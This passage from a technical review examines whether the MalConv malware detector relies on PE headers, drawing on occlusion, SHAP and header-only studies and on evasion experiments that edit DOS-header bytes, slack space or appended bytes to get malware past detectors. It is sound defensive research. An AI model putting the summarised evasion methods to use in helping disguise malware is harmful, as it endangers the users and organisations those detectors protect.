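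The study examined MalConv and AvastNet, a raw-byte network with four convolutional layers and a 512 KB input. In MalConv, 94% of the segments had weights below 0.1 and 0.5% had weights above 0.2. Some influential segments were not code. One contained the web address of DigiCert, which issues certificates for signing software, and pushed MalConv towards a benign verdict. In AvastNet, an import table that included a function for detecting debuggers pushed the score towards malicious.

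The study describes the code sections inconsistently. According to the main text, code accounts for roughly 50% of the weight in half of the programs, but according to a figure caption, about half of the code sections contribute little. Neither version supports the claim that MalConv ignores code altogether, but the study doesn't provide a reliable estimate of code's share of the weight.

The training data is a more serious problem for any conclusion about headers. The malware came from a Microsoft dataset whose files have no PE headers, while the benign files came from ordinary software on a Windows 7 machine. The paper does not mention removing the headers from the benign files. If the headers remained, their presence alone would have been a very strong sign that a file was benign. MalConv reached 96.1% accuracy on test files from the same sources, but it detected only 68 of 88 malware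 samples from another collection. The researchers had chosen that collection because they needed files with headers.

The most dramatic header result concerns a different kind of detector, Anderson and Roth's ensemble of decision trees. In one malware file, the first 4 KB had a weight of 0.93, and every other segment had a weight between -0.03 and 0.03. The study concludes that the detector relies on false causes, but the 0.93 can't all be credited to the headers. This detector gets its features from a parser, which needs the headers to find the sections and the imported functions, so replacing the headers with zeros also removes many features that describe the rest of the file. A raw-byte network has no parser and would still receive every byte outside the hidden segment.

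The header's importance can also vary with the kind of malware. Brosolo and colleagues studied a network that sorts greyscale images of programs into 15 malware families. For the AntiFW family, occlusion, activation maps and SHAP all pointed to the PE header. For Debris, the network focused on an unusual empty area just after the header. For Elkern, the activation maps highlighted the top and bottom of the image, but occlusion found no clear region. Because the network tells malware families apart rather than separating malware from benign files, these results are only indirect evidence about detectors like MalConv.

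### Removing information from the headers

The most direct test would hide all the headers in a large set of malicious and benign files, leave the rest intact, and measure how much accuracy MalConv loses. It would ideally hide the DOS header and the PE headers separately. No known study has done this, although recent work may include one.

Abusnaina, Wang and colleagues (2023) come closest in *Burning the Adversarial Bridges*. They stripped malware of header and debugging information it does not need to run, and left the benign test files unchanged. In a further run, they both trained and tested MalConv on stripped files.

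| Training files | Test malware | AUC | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | original | 0.885 | 46.93% | 56.67% |
| Original | stripped | 0.840 | 27.37% | 34.37% |
| Stripped | stripped | 0.870 | 33.97% | 45.80% |

The AUC fell only slightly, but at a 1% false-alarm rate MalConv lost about two-fifths of its detections. This copy of MalConv therefore depended substantially on information that doesn't affect whether the program runs. Retraining recovered about a third of the loss at that false-alarm rate, so some of the drop probably occurred because the stripped files were unlike the files the model was first trained on.

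The experiment did not mask the whole header, because the information that Windows needs to load the program stayed in place. It also can't separate the effect of the header from that of the debugging information. The training set was small, with 6,000 malicious and 6,000 benign files. All the benign files came from Windows installations, so the network may have learned to recognise Microsoft software. The figures also seem to vary somewhat between training runs. When the researchers also removed the padding at the end of files and reset the unused bytes between sections, detection at a 1% false-alarm rate was 40.75%, higher than with stripping alone.

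### Replacement bytes are evidence too

A detector always receives something in place of the hidden bytes. Random bytes can resemble packed code, and bytes from a benign program can themselves affect the score. Zeros are common in real files but rarely fill a whole header. Even MalConv's padding symbol would be unfamiliar at the start of a program, because in training it appears only after the end of a file. A change in the score can therefore reflect the missing information, the new content or the unusual combination of the new content with the rest of the file.

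Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, analyse this problem for features extracted by a parser. One common form of SHAP fills in missing features from other files. They prove that if groups of features depend on each other, the resulting combinations are distributed differently from those in real programs. In EMBER's 2024 edition, they found that the headers, imports, signature and table pointers are most informative in combination. Replacing one of these groups breaks up the combination and gives the detector a kind of file that was absent from its training data. They did not test raw-byte networks, but the same problem arises when an experimenter replaces a header without changing the sections it describes.

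Retraining the network on files with the region hidden means the altered files match its training data, but it only tests whether the remaining bytes are enough to learn from. The original network may still have relied on the hidden region.

Occlusion and evasion experiments can also seem to disagree because they replace bytes with different content. Fleshman and colleagues replaced up to 2 KB with arbitrary bytes and hardly affected MalConv, while Demetrio and colleagues got 52 of 60 malware files past it by choosing new values for bytes in the DOS header. Arbitrary bytes mostly remove evidence, but bytes chosen to evade the detector can add strong evidence for the wrong verdict. The studies also used different copies of MalConv.

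### The same evidence in several places

Occlusion can miss an important region if another region supplies the same evidence. In this invented example, a detector can recognise a malicious file from either its headers or its code:

| Hidden region | Malicious score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 |
| Headers | 0.94 |
| Code | 0.93 |
| Headers and code | 0.10 |

Hiding the headers lowers the score by 0.83 if the code is already hidden, but by only 0.01 if nothing else is, so hiding the headers alone makes them look irrelevant. The linear function in *Instance attack* gives each segment a single weight, so it can't represent both effects. MalConv's global max pooling makes such cases likely, because when a filter's strongest window is hidden, the next strongest can replace it.

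SHAP, which averages over the possible combinations, gives 0.42 to the headers and 0.43 to the code. Both regions now receive credit, but each gets only about half of what it would have had alone. Mohseni and colleagues prove that, for one form of SHAP, $m$ features with exactly the same information each receive $1/m$ of the credit. When they added an exact copy of each of 20 features to a tree-based detector, the credit of the originals fell by 49.5%, although the detector's performance stayed the same.

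Testing combinations of hidden regions would expose this redundancy, but the number of combinations doubles with each added region, and twenty regions give over a million. For the dispute about MalConv, a good start would be to test four versions of each file: intact, with the headers hidden, with the code hidden, and with both hidden.

Other work suggests that PE files contain considerable redundancy. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) trained MalConv on files with most of their bytes randomly deleted, then classified each test file by a vote over many copies with bytes deleted in the same way. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, accuracy on one dataset was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for an ordinary MalConv. At that rate, each copy keeps on average less than one byte of the DOS header. Accuracy fell further on a second dataset, from 98.9% to 86.9% with 99% of the bytes deleted.

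The vote across copies draws on more of the file than any single copy contains, and scattered bytes may preserve more information than one continuous stretch does. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), detectors trained on a single chunk of each file lost accuracy. Huang and colleagues show that MalConv can learn to detect malware without an intact header. But ordinary training doesn't push MalConv to use bytes from across the file, so it may still depend on the headers even when the rest of the file would be enough.

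## Why headers are easy for a network to learn from

Raff, Sylvester and Nicholas found in *Learning the PE Header, Malware Detection with Minimal Domain Knowledge* (2017) that headers alone hold enough information to classify most programs correctly. Their best network ranked a random malicious file above a random benign one 91% to 98% of the time, depending on the test set. MalConv was an attempt to extend that success to whole files.

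A detector can therefore learn to rely on headers simply because they predict the label well. But how well they predict it varies a lot with the source of the files, and that affects whether relying on them counts as a mistake.

### What 328 bytes can predict

Each model received 328 bytes per file: the 64 bytes of the DOS header and the 264 bytes that start at the PE headers. These cover the COFF and optional headers but leave out the DOS stub, the Rich header and nearly all of the section table. Raff, Sylvester and Nicholas excluded the names of imported functions to minimize the use of expert knowledge.

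The study compared five models. One was a fully connected network, which turned each byte into 16 numbers and passed the resulting 5,248 numbers through four hidden layers. Another was an LSTM, a network that reads the bytes in order and keeps a running memory of them. Two ensembles of decision trees, Extra Trees and a random forest, used 115 fields that a parser had extracted from the same bytes. The last model used short byte sequences.

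All five trained on 400,000 files from an anti-virus company (Group B), half of them malware. The test files came from Group B, from Group A (VirusShare malware and benign files from Windows) and from Open Malware, a public collection with no benign files. Raff and colleagues later trained MalConv on the same 400,000 files and compared it with the fully connected network and a whole-file n-gram detector. The accuracy figures in the table weight malware and benign files equally.

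| Model | Input | Group A accuracy | Group A AUC | Group B accuracy | Group B AUC | Open Malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | headers | 90.8% | 0.977 | 83.7% | 0.914 | 89.9% |
| LSTM | headers | 84.2% | 0.967 | 77.5% | 0.867 | 79.7% |
| Extra Trees | header fields | 86.4% | 0.972 | 80.7% | 0.861 | 85.5% |
| Random forest | header fields | 78.9% | 0.968 | 82.3% | 0.912 | 64.4% |
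| 3-byte sequences | headers | 71.2% | 0.914 | 77.8% | 0.873 | 61.5% |
| MalConv | whole file | 88.1% | 0.985 | 89.6% | 0.958 | not reported |
| Byte n-grams | whole file | 87.0% | 0.984 | 92.5% | 0.979 | 81.2% |

The fully connected network came close to MalConv, even though MalConv can read about 6,000 times as many bytes. Based on AUC, the network ranked 8.6% of malicious–benign pairs in Group B in the wrong order, compared with 4.2% for MalConv and 2.1% for the n-gram detector. The headers therefore contain much of the information needed to tell malware from benign files, but a model that also reads the rest of the file can at least halve the errors.

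On Group A, the header network has higher accuracy than MalConv but a lower AUC. The AUC is the safer comparison because the header network's accuracy varied widely during training. Its 90.8% accuracy comes from the best of 35 passes through the training data. With the worst pass, accuracy on Group A was 54.1%, hardly better than guessing.

The AUC stayed high throughout, so the network still ranked the files well, but its threshold for calling a file malicious was wrong. Correcting the threshold with just 20 labelled files from Group A raised accuracy from 54.1% to 93.3%. The random forest shows a similar mismatch, with an AUC of 0.968 on Group A but an accuracy of only 78.9%. Raff, Sylvester and Nicholas suspect that the headers themselves, rather than any one model, cause the mismatch. The header features that suggest malware seem to carry over between collections better than the threshold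 does.

Another oddity is that models trained on Group B had a higher AUC on Group A than on Group B, probably because Group A is easier. Nearly all its benign files are from Microsoft, and a uniform set of harmless programs is easier to tell apart from malware than the varied software on people's computers.

Later work also found headers useful but did not find them sufficient. Jiang and Stamp (2025), in *Multimodal Techniques for Malware Classification*, trained three kinds of model on headers, sections and whole files, then combined the outputs of the header and section models. The best combination outperformed the best single model, so headers and sections probably provide partly different evidence.

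### Models that learned to recognise Microsoft

In *An Investigation of Byte N-Gram Features for Malware Classification*, Raff, Zak and colleagues (2016) built Group A from public malware and the contents of Windows installations, as most earlier researchers had done for their datasets. Only 1,195 of its 269,431 benign training files came from outside those installations. For Group B, they asked the anti-virus company for files typical of desktop computers, excluding Microsoft's own programs.

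After training on Group A, their n-gram detector reached 99.7% accuracy on Group A's test files but only 68.1% on Group B's. The first byte sequences it selected included fragments of the text "Microsoft Corporation". The researchers concluded that it had learned to recognise Windows executables instead of malware.

The detector's errors on the few benign files from other sources support this explanation. It wrongly flagged 39% of the files from Cygwin and MinGW, two sets of programming tools, and 43% of those from a freeware site, even though it had seen all of these files, labelled as benign, during training.

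Models trained on header fields alone also did much worse on files from another group. When Raff, Sylvester and Nicholas trained their random forest on Group A, its accuracy was 99.5% on Group A's test files and 71.5% on Group B's. The accuracy of Extra Trees fell from 99.1% to 69.9%. Extra Trees still detected 99.9% of Open Malware, but that collection contains only malware, so a model that flags everything not made by Microsoft would get a similar score.

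A high score on headers is therefore hard to interpret unless the test files come from a different source than the training files. The score may reflect a difference between the headers of malware and harmless software, or only a difference between one company's headers and everyone else's.

The Microsoft artefact probably doesn't explain the first evidence that MalConv relies on headers. The copy with about 59% of its winning windows in the headers was trained on the anti-virus company's files, and the company had excluded Microsoft programs. The artefact is a more serious concern for later experiments whose benign training files came from Windows installations, such as the stripping experiment by Abusnaina and colleagues.

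### Build tools, signatures and packing

Malware writers and software companies build their programs differently, and headers record some of the differences. Coull and Gardner's account of the Rich header and the missing signature in WannaCry already gave two examples. Results from the header-only models suggest that such differences matter across a whole collection.

Raff, Sylvester and Nicholas scored each field by how much it helped Extra Trees separate malware from benign files, relative to the most helpful field. The flag that marks a file as a library (DLL) came first, with a score of 1.00. The size of the digital signature scored 0.42, and the size of the table of exported functions, which libraries normally have, scored 0.33. The LSTM gave extra weight to bytes linked to nine of the top ten fields, although it was not given the location of any field.

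The DLL flag is a strange sign of malware, since being a library isn't suspicious. The paper doesn't explain its rank, but the mixture of files offers a plausible reason. Suppose half the training files are malware, and that 60% of the benign files but only 10% of the malware are libraries. A file that is not a library is then malicious with probability

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.4} \approx 0.69$$

and a library is benign with probability $0.6/0.7 \approx 0.86$. A single bit would be quite informative in this invented collection. In another collection, where libraries were equally common in both classes, it would be useless. This is one way in which header evidence can work well on one set of files and poorly on the next.

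Packing makes headers even more useful to a network because it hides the original code but cannot hide the headers. Windows has to read them to start the program, as Fleshman and colleagues point out. After packing, though, the headers describe the packed file and its unpacking routine, so a network may learn what a packer's output looks like instead of anything about the program inside.

Packed files still contain usable evidence. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) reports that static models handled common packers better than one might expect, and notes that useful byte sequences can come from headers and data sections. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) says that for models to cope with packing, the packers must not be too novel and the training data must reflect how common each one is.

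Packing also leaves traces in several places in a file. Mohseni and colleagues treat it as one hidden cause that affects many of the file's features. Packing is probably easier for a network to learn because the network doesn't have to find one particular field to detect it.

Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, tested how the share of benign files that are packed affects what a classifier learns. They ran six experiments with 8,792 files each. In each experiment, half the files were packed malware and half were benign, and the benign half went in steps from entirely unpacked to entirely packed. To find the most important features, they used TRUSTEE, which builds a small decision tree to imitate a classifier. They then looked up those features in the files by hand.

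They report that 85–90% of the important features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. Most of these were traces of packing, header metadata or fragments of text. This remained true when every file was packed, because the classifier used other artefacts instead of behaviour once the simplest shortcut was removed.

The result fits the suspicion about headers, but it is indirect evidence about MalConv because the classifier received features from a parser, not raw bytes. The six experiments also included no unpacked malware, so most of the malicious code was compressed or encrypted, and a static model would have had trouble learning from it anyway.

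### One label for two million positions

MalConv trains on a single label per file, malicious or benign, while a translation model gets an error signal at every word. Raff and colleagues describe MalConv's training as one error signal for two million positions. A file that fills the original input has more than 4,000 windows, and the label doesn't indicate which of them matter.

Headers should have an advantage under these conditions. Every PE file has them, so the same fields appear in every training example. A sequence of instructions that indicates malware might occur in only one malicious program out of a thousand, and in a different place each time. Max pooling makes such a sequence harder to learn, because each filter learns only from the window that currently gives its largest response. A filter that does not yet respond to the instructions may never learn from them.

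This is a reasonable account of training, but there is little direct evidence for it. When Raff and colleagues increased the training set from 400,000 files to about two million, MalConv's AUC on Group B rose from 0.958 to 0.982, and its accuracy on Group A rose from 88.1% to 94.0%. But they did not count the winning windows before and after the increase, so nobody knows whether the model trained on more files relied less on headers.

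### The 500-byte grid

The position of the headers may also make them easier for a network to learn from, but this is an inference from MalConv's design and the PE format, not an experimental result.

A filter applies the same weights to the DOS header in every file because it has separate weights for each of the 500 positions in a window, and the first window always starts at byte 0.

Sections usually start at multiples of 512 bytes. If a section starts at byte $512k$, where $k$ is a whole number, its distance from the start of the window it falls in is

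$$512k \bmod 500 = 12k \bmod 500$$

Each additional 512-byte block therefore moves the section's start 12 bytes further into its window. In the small program that Anderson and Roth describe, the code starts at byte 1,024, which is 24 bytes into the third window. If the next section follows directly, it starts at byte 4,608, which is 108 bytes into the tenth window. With one more block of code, it would start 120 bytes into the eleventh window.

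The pattern repeats only after 125 blocks, or 64,000 bytes, so a section can start at 125 different positions within a window. A filter that learned to recognise the start of a section at one position would apply the wrong weights at the other 124. Learning each position separately would use nearly all of MalConv's 128 filters on a single pattern. Patterns deeper inside a section have the same problem, often worse, because functions and instructions vary in length.

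The position of the PE headers varies between files because they come after a stub and sometimes a Rich header. They might start at byte 128 in one file and byte 232 in another, for example. But only a few layouts are common, and with either of those starting points the COFF and optional headers end before byte 500. A single filter can then weigh the DLL flag, the signature entry and the linker version together. The layout also provides some information about the build tools.

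Raff, Sylvester and Nicholas removed even this variation in their header-only experiment by cutting out everything between the DOS header and the PE headers, so the PE headers always started at position 64 of the input. MalConv receives files with the original spacing, so the fully connected network's success may overstate how easily MalConv could learn the same fields.

Several results limit how much the grid can explain. The first section often starts at byte 1,024, so the opening bytes of the code can also have a regular position. BBDNN moves one byte at a time and has no grid in its first layer, but the strongest first-layer responses to malware in its small model were still in the headers. The n-gram detector is the hardest to explain by the grid, because it ignores position completely yet, according to Raff and colleagues, drew almost all its information from the PE header.

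A model can therefore rely on headers even when their position isn't fixed, though a fixed position could still strengthen the tendency in MalConv. One could test this by starting the grid at a random point in each training file, so that the headers' position is no more regular than that of other content, and then counting the winning windows again.

### Whether relying on headers is a mistake

Raff and colleagues expected any detector to learn a lot from the header, which they describe as the "most structured and accessible portion of a binary". Demetrio and colleagues call the features behind MalConv's verdicts "unreliable and spurious", but Coull and Gardner found that BBDNN used headers much as a malware analyst would. Perasso and colleagues cite work on both sides and object that none of it measures the problem.

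The disagreement is partly about which bytes count as the header. The evidence that MalConv relies on the header is strongest for the 58 bytes of the DOS header that Windows ignores.

However, the header-only study gives some reason to doubt that these bytes help much in predicting the label. The models could use the whole DOS header, but the tree models gave its fields almost no importance. In the LSTM, only the header's first and last bytes were among the 70 bytes with the most weight, and both belong to parts that Windows uses. The last byte's weight is ambiguous because the LSTM's memory at that point also contains the 63 bytes before it, but the LSTM's results still agree with those of the tree models.

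If the unused bytes predict so little, integrated gradients may give them weight in MalConv mostly because the method compares each file with an empty one. The training data could also explain the weight. The header-only models were trained on the anti-virus company's files, while Demetrio and colleagues examined a copy of MalConv trained on EMBER, where unusual DOS headers might correlate more strongly with the labels.

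Fields such as the checksum do help to identify malware, which is why analysts and feature-based detectors use them. Coull and Gardner have good evidence that BBDNN used them too. Mohseni and colleagues prove that one form of SHAP can credit a feature that the classifier ignores, if another feature carries the same information. GradientSHAP, which Coull and Gardner used, does not have this particular fault, because a byte that the network ignores has a gradient of zero and gets no credit.

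But the correlation may be spurious even though it matches expert practice. A wrong checksum reflects how people build malware, not what the malware does, and the habit could change. An analyst who notices a wrong checksum can examine the code before deciding, whereas a detector may have little other evidence. A malware author can also change the checksum without changing the program's behaviour. The problem with signatures is somewhat different, because a network can learn that the header has an entry for a signature but can't check whether the signature is valid, and a signature is only worth trusting if it is.

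Malware authors can't give arbitrary values to the header fields that Windows needs to load a program, so these fields are harder to fake than others. Some also reflect how the program works, such as the section sizes that BBDNN used to classify WannaCry.

A field that is hard to fake can still be a poor sign of malware. The DLL flag affects how Windows loads a file, so a malware author can't simply flip it, but it has nothing to do with whether the file is harmful. If the flag helped Extra Trees only because the training data contained more benign libraries than malicious ones, the correlation was spurious even though the flag is hard to fake. A checksum, by contrast, is easy to forge but often a fair clue. Demetrio and colleagues treat unreliable and spurious features as one problem, and much of the dispute comes from that.

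The training data can matter more than the header fields. With the same 115 fields, a random forest trained on Group A lost 28 percentage points of accuracy when tested on Group B's test files, while one trained on Group B lost only about three when tested on Group A's. This supports the caveat about training data that Demetrio and colleagues give in their introduction but leave out of their abstract.

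A detector can therefore reasonably rely on the PE headers, unless the pattern it learns from them is specific to one collection of files, as it was with Microsoft's. Testing the detector on files from another source can reveal this problem, but not how it would respond to a malware author who changes the headers on purpose, because the files in both collections date from before anyone had a reason to mislead it.

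## Evasion experiments as tests of what the model relies on

In an evasion experiment, researchers change some of the bytes in malware files that a detector catches, then count how many it classifies as benign. The malware must still work, so most changes either alter bytes that Windows ignores or add new ones. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups evaded MalConv with changes to the DOS header, the slack, the overlay and the code.

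In 2019, Demetrio and colleagues presented their header result as a demonstration that MalConv bases its verdicts on unreliable header features. By the same reasoning, successful overlay attacks would show that MalConv also bases its verdicts on the overlay, even when the file had no overlay until researchers added one. Evasion rates are informative, but they measure how often modified malware escapes detection, which is slightly different from how much the model relies on the modified bytes.

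### Reliance and sensitivity

A detector relies on a region if its verdict on the original file draws on the evidence there, so that removing the evidence would change the score. It is sensitive to a region if there is some content that would change the score when placed there. Occlusion uses replacement bytes chosen in advance and comes closer to testing reliance. An evasion experiment tests sensitivity because it searches for the replacement that lowers the malicious score most:

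$$S_R = f(x) - \min_{r} f(x_{R \to r})$$

The minimum covers every possible content $r$ of the region $R$, so $S_R$ is at least as large as the drop from any single occlusion. Sensitivity to a region is necessary, but not sufficient, for a detector to rely on that region for its malicious verdict.

No experiment can try every possible content, because even 58 bytes have $256^{58}$ possible values, or about $10^{140}$. Researchers have to search, so their results give only a lower bound on $S_R$. A successful search proves that the detector is sensitive to the region, but a failed one may only mean that the search was poor.

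The search also depends on what the researchers know. In a white-box experiment, they have the trained network and can use its gradients to choose the bytes. In a black-box experiment, they see only its output. In a transfer experiment, they choose the bytes using one network and test them on another. Random bytes are a useful control in all three, because they show how much of the effect comes from merely disturbing the region.

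### Fifty-eight bytes of the DOS header

In the best-known white-box header experiment, Demetrio and colleagues changed only the 58 unused bytes of the DOS header in 60 malware files from two public collections, and 52 of the files (87%) evaded MalConv. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 93%, but even 76% would be high for a change to 0.006% of the input. The result shows that this copy of MalConv had not learned to ignore bytes that have no effect on a modern system.

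It does not show that those bytes supplied the evidence for the original verdicts. They share MalConv's first window with part of the PE headers, and each filter's gate responds to the whole window. Suppose that a filter's weighted sum is 4 and its gate's sum is 2, and that both come entirely from the PE headers. The response is

$$4\,\sigma(2) \approx 3.5$$

New bytes in the DOS header might add −5 to the gate's sum and nothing to the other, which gives

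$$4\,\sigma(-3) \approx 0.2$$

The evidence the model used was in the PE headers, but the DOS header could cancel its effect. Nobody has checked how often this happened in the 52 files. Demetrio and colleagues report no run that put random values in the same 58 bytes and no run that changed 58 bytes elsewhere in the file. Either would have helped to distinguish a model that relies on those bytes from one that is only sensitive to changes in them.

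A later review, *A Comparison of State-of-the-Art Techniques for Generating Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Dasgupta and Osman, 2021), greatly overstates the size of the change, giving it as a little over 8,000 modifications per file. Dasgupta and Osman multiplied 150 passes of the search by 58 bytes, which gives 8,700. But the search revised the same 58 bytes on every pass, so the finished file differs from the original in at most 58 places. The 150 passes also come from a graph of one file's score, which the review mistakenly describes as a graph of the evasion rate. The error in the byte count affects the interpretation because the 58 bytes all fit in one of MalConv's windows, while 8,700 separate bytes would fill more than 17.

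### The same edit on 306 files

Dasgupta and Osman also ran their own comparison, which is more useful than their summary of the earlier one. They tested three methods on 306 Windows malware files against a MalConv trained on EMBER, with the usual threshold of 0.5. Two methods had white-box access: one changed the 58 header bytes, and the other appended bytes to the end of the file. The third, GAMMA, was a black-box method that added content from benign programs.

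The header edit had the highest evasion rate, although the paper gives the rates only in a graph. Most files that evaded detection did so within three passes. GAMMA's evasion rate was close to the header edit's, and appending bytes had the lowest. The comparison between the header and the end of the file is fairly well controlled, because the files, the trained network and the kind of access were the same. It suggests that MalConv is much easier to mislead through the DOS header than through the overlay.

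None of the three methods worked on any file that MalConv had scored as malicious with 100% confidence. Dasgupta and Osman could not explain this, but the likely cause is rounding. When a score is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient is effectively zero and small improvements do not change the output. A better search method might still work on those files.

Dasgupta and Osman found more suggestive evidence about headers by accident. They first considered using SOREL-20M, a public collection that contains disarmed malware, but MalConv classified most of the samples as benign before anyone tried to evade it. They suspected that the header changes used to disarm the files were responsible, and chose another collection. If they were right, disarming the files served as a header occlusion test, with replacement bytes that nobody had optimised against MalConv. But they did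 not have the original files for comparison, and MalConv may have been poor at detecting malware from that source even with the headers intact.

### Header edits on several networks

In *Adversarial EXEmples*, Demetrio and colleagues compared MalConv with four versions of BBDNN, two trained on EMBER and two on a private dataset of 16.3 million files. They tested the models on 104 malware files. The paper shows detection rates only in graphs, so the table summarises its description of the white-box results.

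| What changed | Bytes | MalConv | BBDNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused bytes of the DOS header | 58 | effective | generally ineffective |
| All the unused space before the PE headers | 118–290 | effective | substantially lower detection |
| The same space, enlarged with new bytes | 630–4,386 | effective | effective |
| New bytes before the first section | 1,024–4,096 | much less effective | effective |

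Among these networks, only MalConv was seriously vulnerable to the 58-byte edit. But BBDNN was also sensitive to the start of the file, since its detection rate fell when the researchers also changed the bytes between the DOS header and the PE headers. These bytes contain the DOS stub and, in many files, the Rich header, which Coull and Gardner had found to influence BBDNN. Demetrio and colleagues suspect that spurious correlations explain the drop. The larger edit also let the search change two to five times as many bytes, which may partly explain its success.

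The insertions are harder to interpret because they add content and also move existing content. If a network has learned to use the checksum at a particular position, inserting bytes that push the PE headers further into the file puts something else at that position. In MalConv, an insertion usually also changes where the window boundaries fall in everything after it.

Some of the effect probably comes from the displacement. In the transfer experiments, insertions optimised against one network generally lowered detection by the other raw-byte networks too, as one would expect if the change of position mattered more than the particular bytes. Inserting neutral bytes of the same length would be a better test, but the paper reports no such control.

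In the transfer experiments, MalConv's detection rate fell when the researchers filled all the unused space before the PE headers with bytes chosen to mislead a different network. Those bytes were not tuned to MalConv, so this test is closer to occlusion than the white-box experiments are. The drop suggests that the original contents of that space helped MalConv reach its verdicts, or at least that unfamiliar contents interfered with them.

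However, a higher threshold made evasion easier than in 2019. Demetrio and colleagues set each detector to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which raised MalConv's threshold from 0.5 to 0.99. A file whose score fell from 0.995 to 0.98 would have counted as an evasion, although its score still meant it was almost certainly malicious. 37 of the 104 files were also in EMBER, so the detectors trained on that dataset may have been trained on some of them.

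### Bytes added at the end of the file

Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, tested 200 malware files with white-box access to MalConv. They left the original bytes unchanged and appended up to 10,000 new ones, about 1% of the input. The evasion rate reached 60% when they used gradients to choose the new bytes, but random bytes had little effect. MalConv was therefore responding to the content of the new bytes and not just to the extra length. In one file that evaded detection, a few byte values made up most of the appended content.

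Kolosnjaji and colleagues' copy of MalConv was not a strong detector. They trained it on half of a collection of 13,195 files, and it missed about 15% of the malware in the other half, with large differences between training runs. They acknowledge that the small dataset may have made evasion easier.

They also measured the average size of the gradient at each position, which was much larger at the start of the file. Demetrio and colleagues later cited this as support for their finding that MalConv gives most weight to the beginning. But files differ in length, as Kolosnjaji and colleagues point out, so later positions more often hold only padding. If half the files end before a given position, the average there will tend to be low even if MalConv uses the remaining files' bytes as much as any others. The averages are therefore weak evidence about whether MalConv relies on headers.

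Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018) achieved a much higher evasion rate with far fewer bytes in *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*. Again with white-box access, they placed 500 to 999 bytes in slack space or at the end of the file, and about 99% of the files evaded detection. Larger blocks of up to 2,500 bytes did no better. This is consistent with MalConv's design, because even the smallest block could fill one complete 500-byte window, and one window can supply the largest response for many filters at once.

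Kreuk and colleagues then used 223 malware files from five families to find out what the blocks' effect depended on. When they moved a block from the end of a file to the middle, all the files still evaded detection. When they put a block made for one file into another, 75% did. The effect must therefore have depended little on the block's location or the rest of the program. They also plotted the average activation along one file and found that the peak had moved to the new block.

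The 99% is hard to generalise because of the training data. As in *Instance attack*, the training malware came from the Microsoft dataset, whose files lack PE headers, so the network may have learned that headers suggest a benign file. The malware in the evasion tests had its headers intact, so it may have started close to the threshold. The paper does not give its scores before the change.

### The effect of the training set

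Suciu and colleagues repeated the appending experiment on three copies of MalConv, one trained on 8,598 files, one on EMBER and one on 12.5 million files. They tested each copy on 400 malware files that it had correctly detected. They used white-box access but calculated the gradient only once per file, whereas both Kolosnjaji and colleagues and Kreuk and colleagues had recalculated it repeatedly. The table gives the evasion rates.

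| Bytes appended | Small training set | EMBER | Large training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 13% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 18% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 26% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 33% | 71% |

The copy trained on the most data was the easiest to evade, although it was a much better detector than the copy trained on the least, with an AUC of 0.97 against 0.82 on the same test files. Suciu and colleagues think the weaker copy seemed almost immune because it had overfitted, so a single gradient calculation gave little useful guidance about which bytes to choose. Kolosnjaji and colleagues had reached 60% evasion on a copy with a similarly small training set by recalculating the gradient. A low evasion rate can therefore result from a weak search rather than an insensitive model.

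However, when Suciu and colleagues implemented the repeated-gradient method of Kolosnjaji and colleagues, no files evaded detection. They noticed that some bytes cycled through the same few values without settling. One known difference between the two studies is that Suciu and colleagues' MalConv used a special padding symbol, while Kolosnjaji and colleagues padded with zero bytes. In *Adversarial EXEmples*, Demetrio and colleagues found appending quite effective against the EMBER copy, at the stricter threshold of 0.99. The discrepancy may be due to the threshold, the implementation or both.

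Suciu and colleagues included two controls. In the first, they appended random bytes, which never fooled any copy, whatever the number of bytes. In the second, they appended bytes from the beginning of benign files, on the theory that the headers are the most influential part. Appending 10,000 of these bytes fooled the small copy in 9% of cases, the EMBER copy in 2% and the large copy in 1%.

This counts against a simple version of the header claim, in which MalConv recognises a benign header anywhere in a file and treats the file as benign. But the test was not quite fair, because a header copied to the end of a file usually starts at a different point within a 500-byte window, so the filters receive different input. The malware's own headers also remained in place, along with any evidence of malice they contained. Benign content can help malware evade detection when a search selects it,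 as in GAMMA, which was effective against both MalConv and EMBER's decision-tree detector in *Adversarial EXEmples*.

### Slack, and tests without gradients

Slack offers less room than the end of a file, but it lies next to real content. Suciu and colleagues changed an average of 291 slack bytes per file on the EMBER copy, and 15% of the files evaded detection. Attacks that appended bytes needed roughly 500 to reach a similar rate. On the copy with the large training set, they changed an average of 1,117 slack bytes per file, and 28% evaded detection.

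The slack results show that a model can be sensitive to bytes it does not appear to rely on much. The EMBER copy had very small gradients at the slack bytes, which Suciu and colleagues took to mean that those bytes were not important for classification. Changing a few hundred of them still altered the verdict for about one file in seven. A slack byte shares its window with neighbouring code or data, so changing it can strengthen or suppress the filter's existing response.

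Evasive files made for one copy almost never worked on another. When Suciu and colleagues tested files made for the EMBER copy on the large copy, and vice versa, at most 2 of 400 evaded detection. Both copies were vulnerable to the same kind of change, but the specific bytes that misled one had no special effect on the other.

*MAB-Malware* (2020) tested detectors without using gradients or any other access to their internals. It combined many kinds of change, then reduced the changes in each evasive file to the smallest set that still worked. The remaining changes help identify the cause of the evasion. For two machine-learning detectors, the most important change was appending bytes to the overlay, and changes of only a few bytes had almost no effect. For the commercial antivirus products, changing a single byte was sometimes enough to evade detection. One of these products apparently relied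 on a fingerprint of the code section, which any change to the code would break.

In 2019, Demetrio and colleagues used MalConv's gradients to compute the values of the 58 header bytes. Their result is compatible with the weak effect of small changes if only a tiny fraction of small edits can mislead the detector and a search without gradients rarely finds them.

### Changes to the program's instructions

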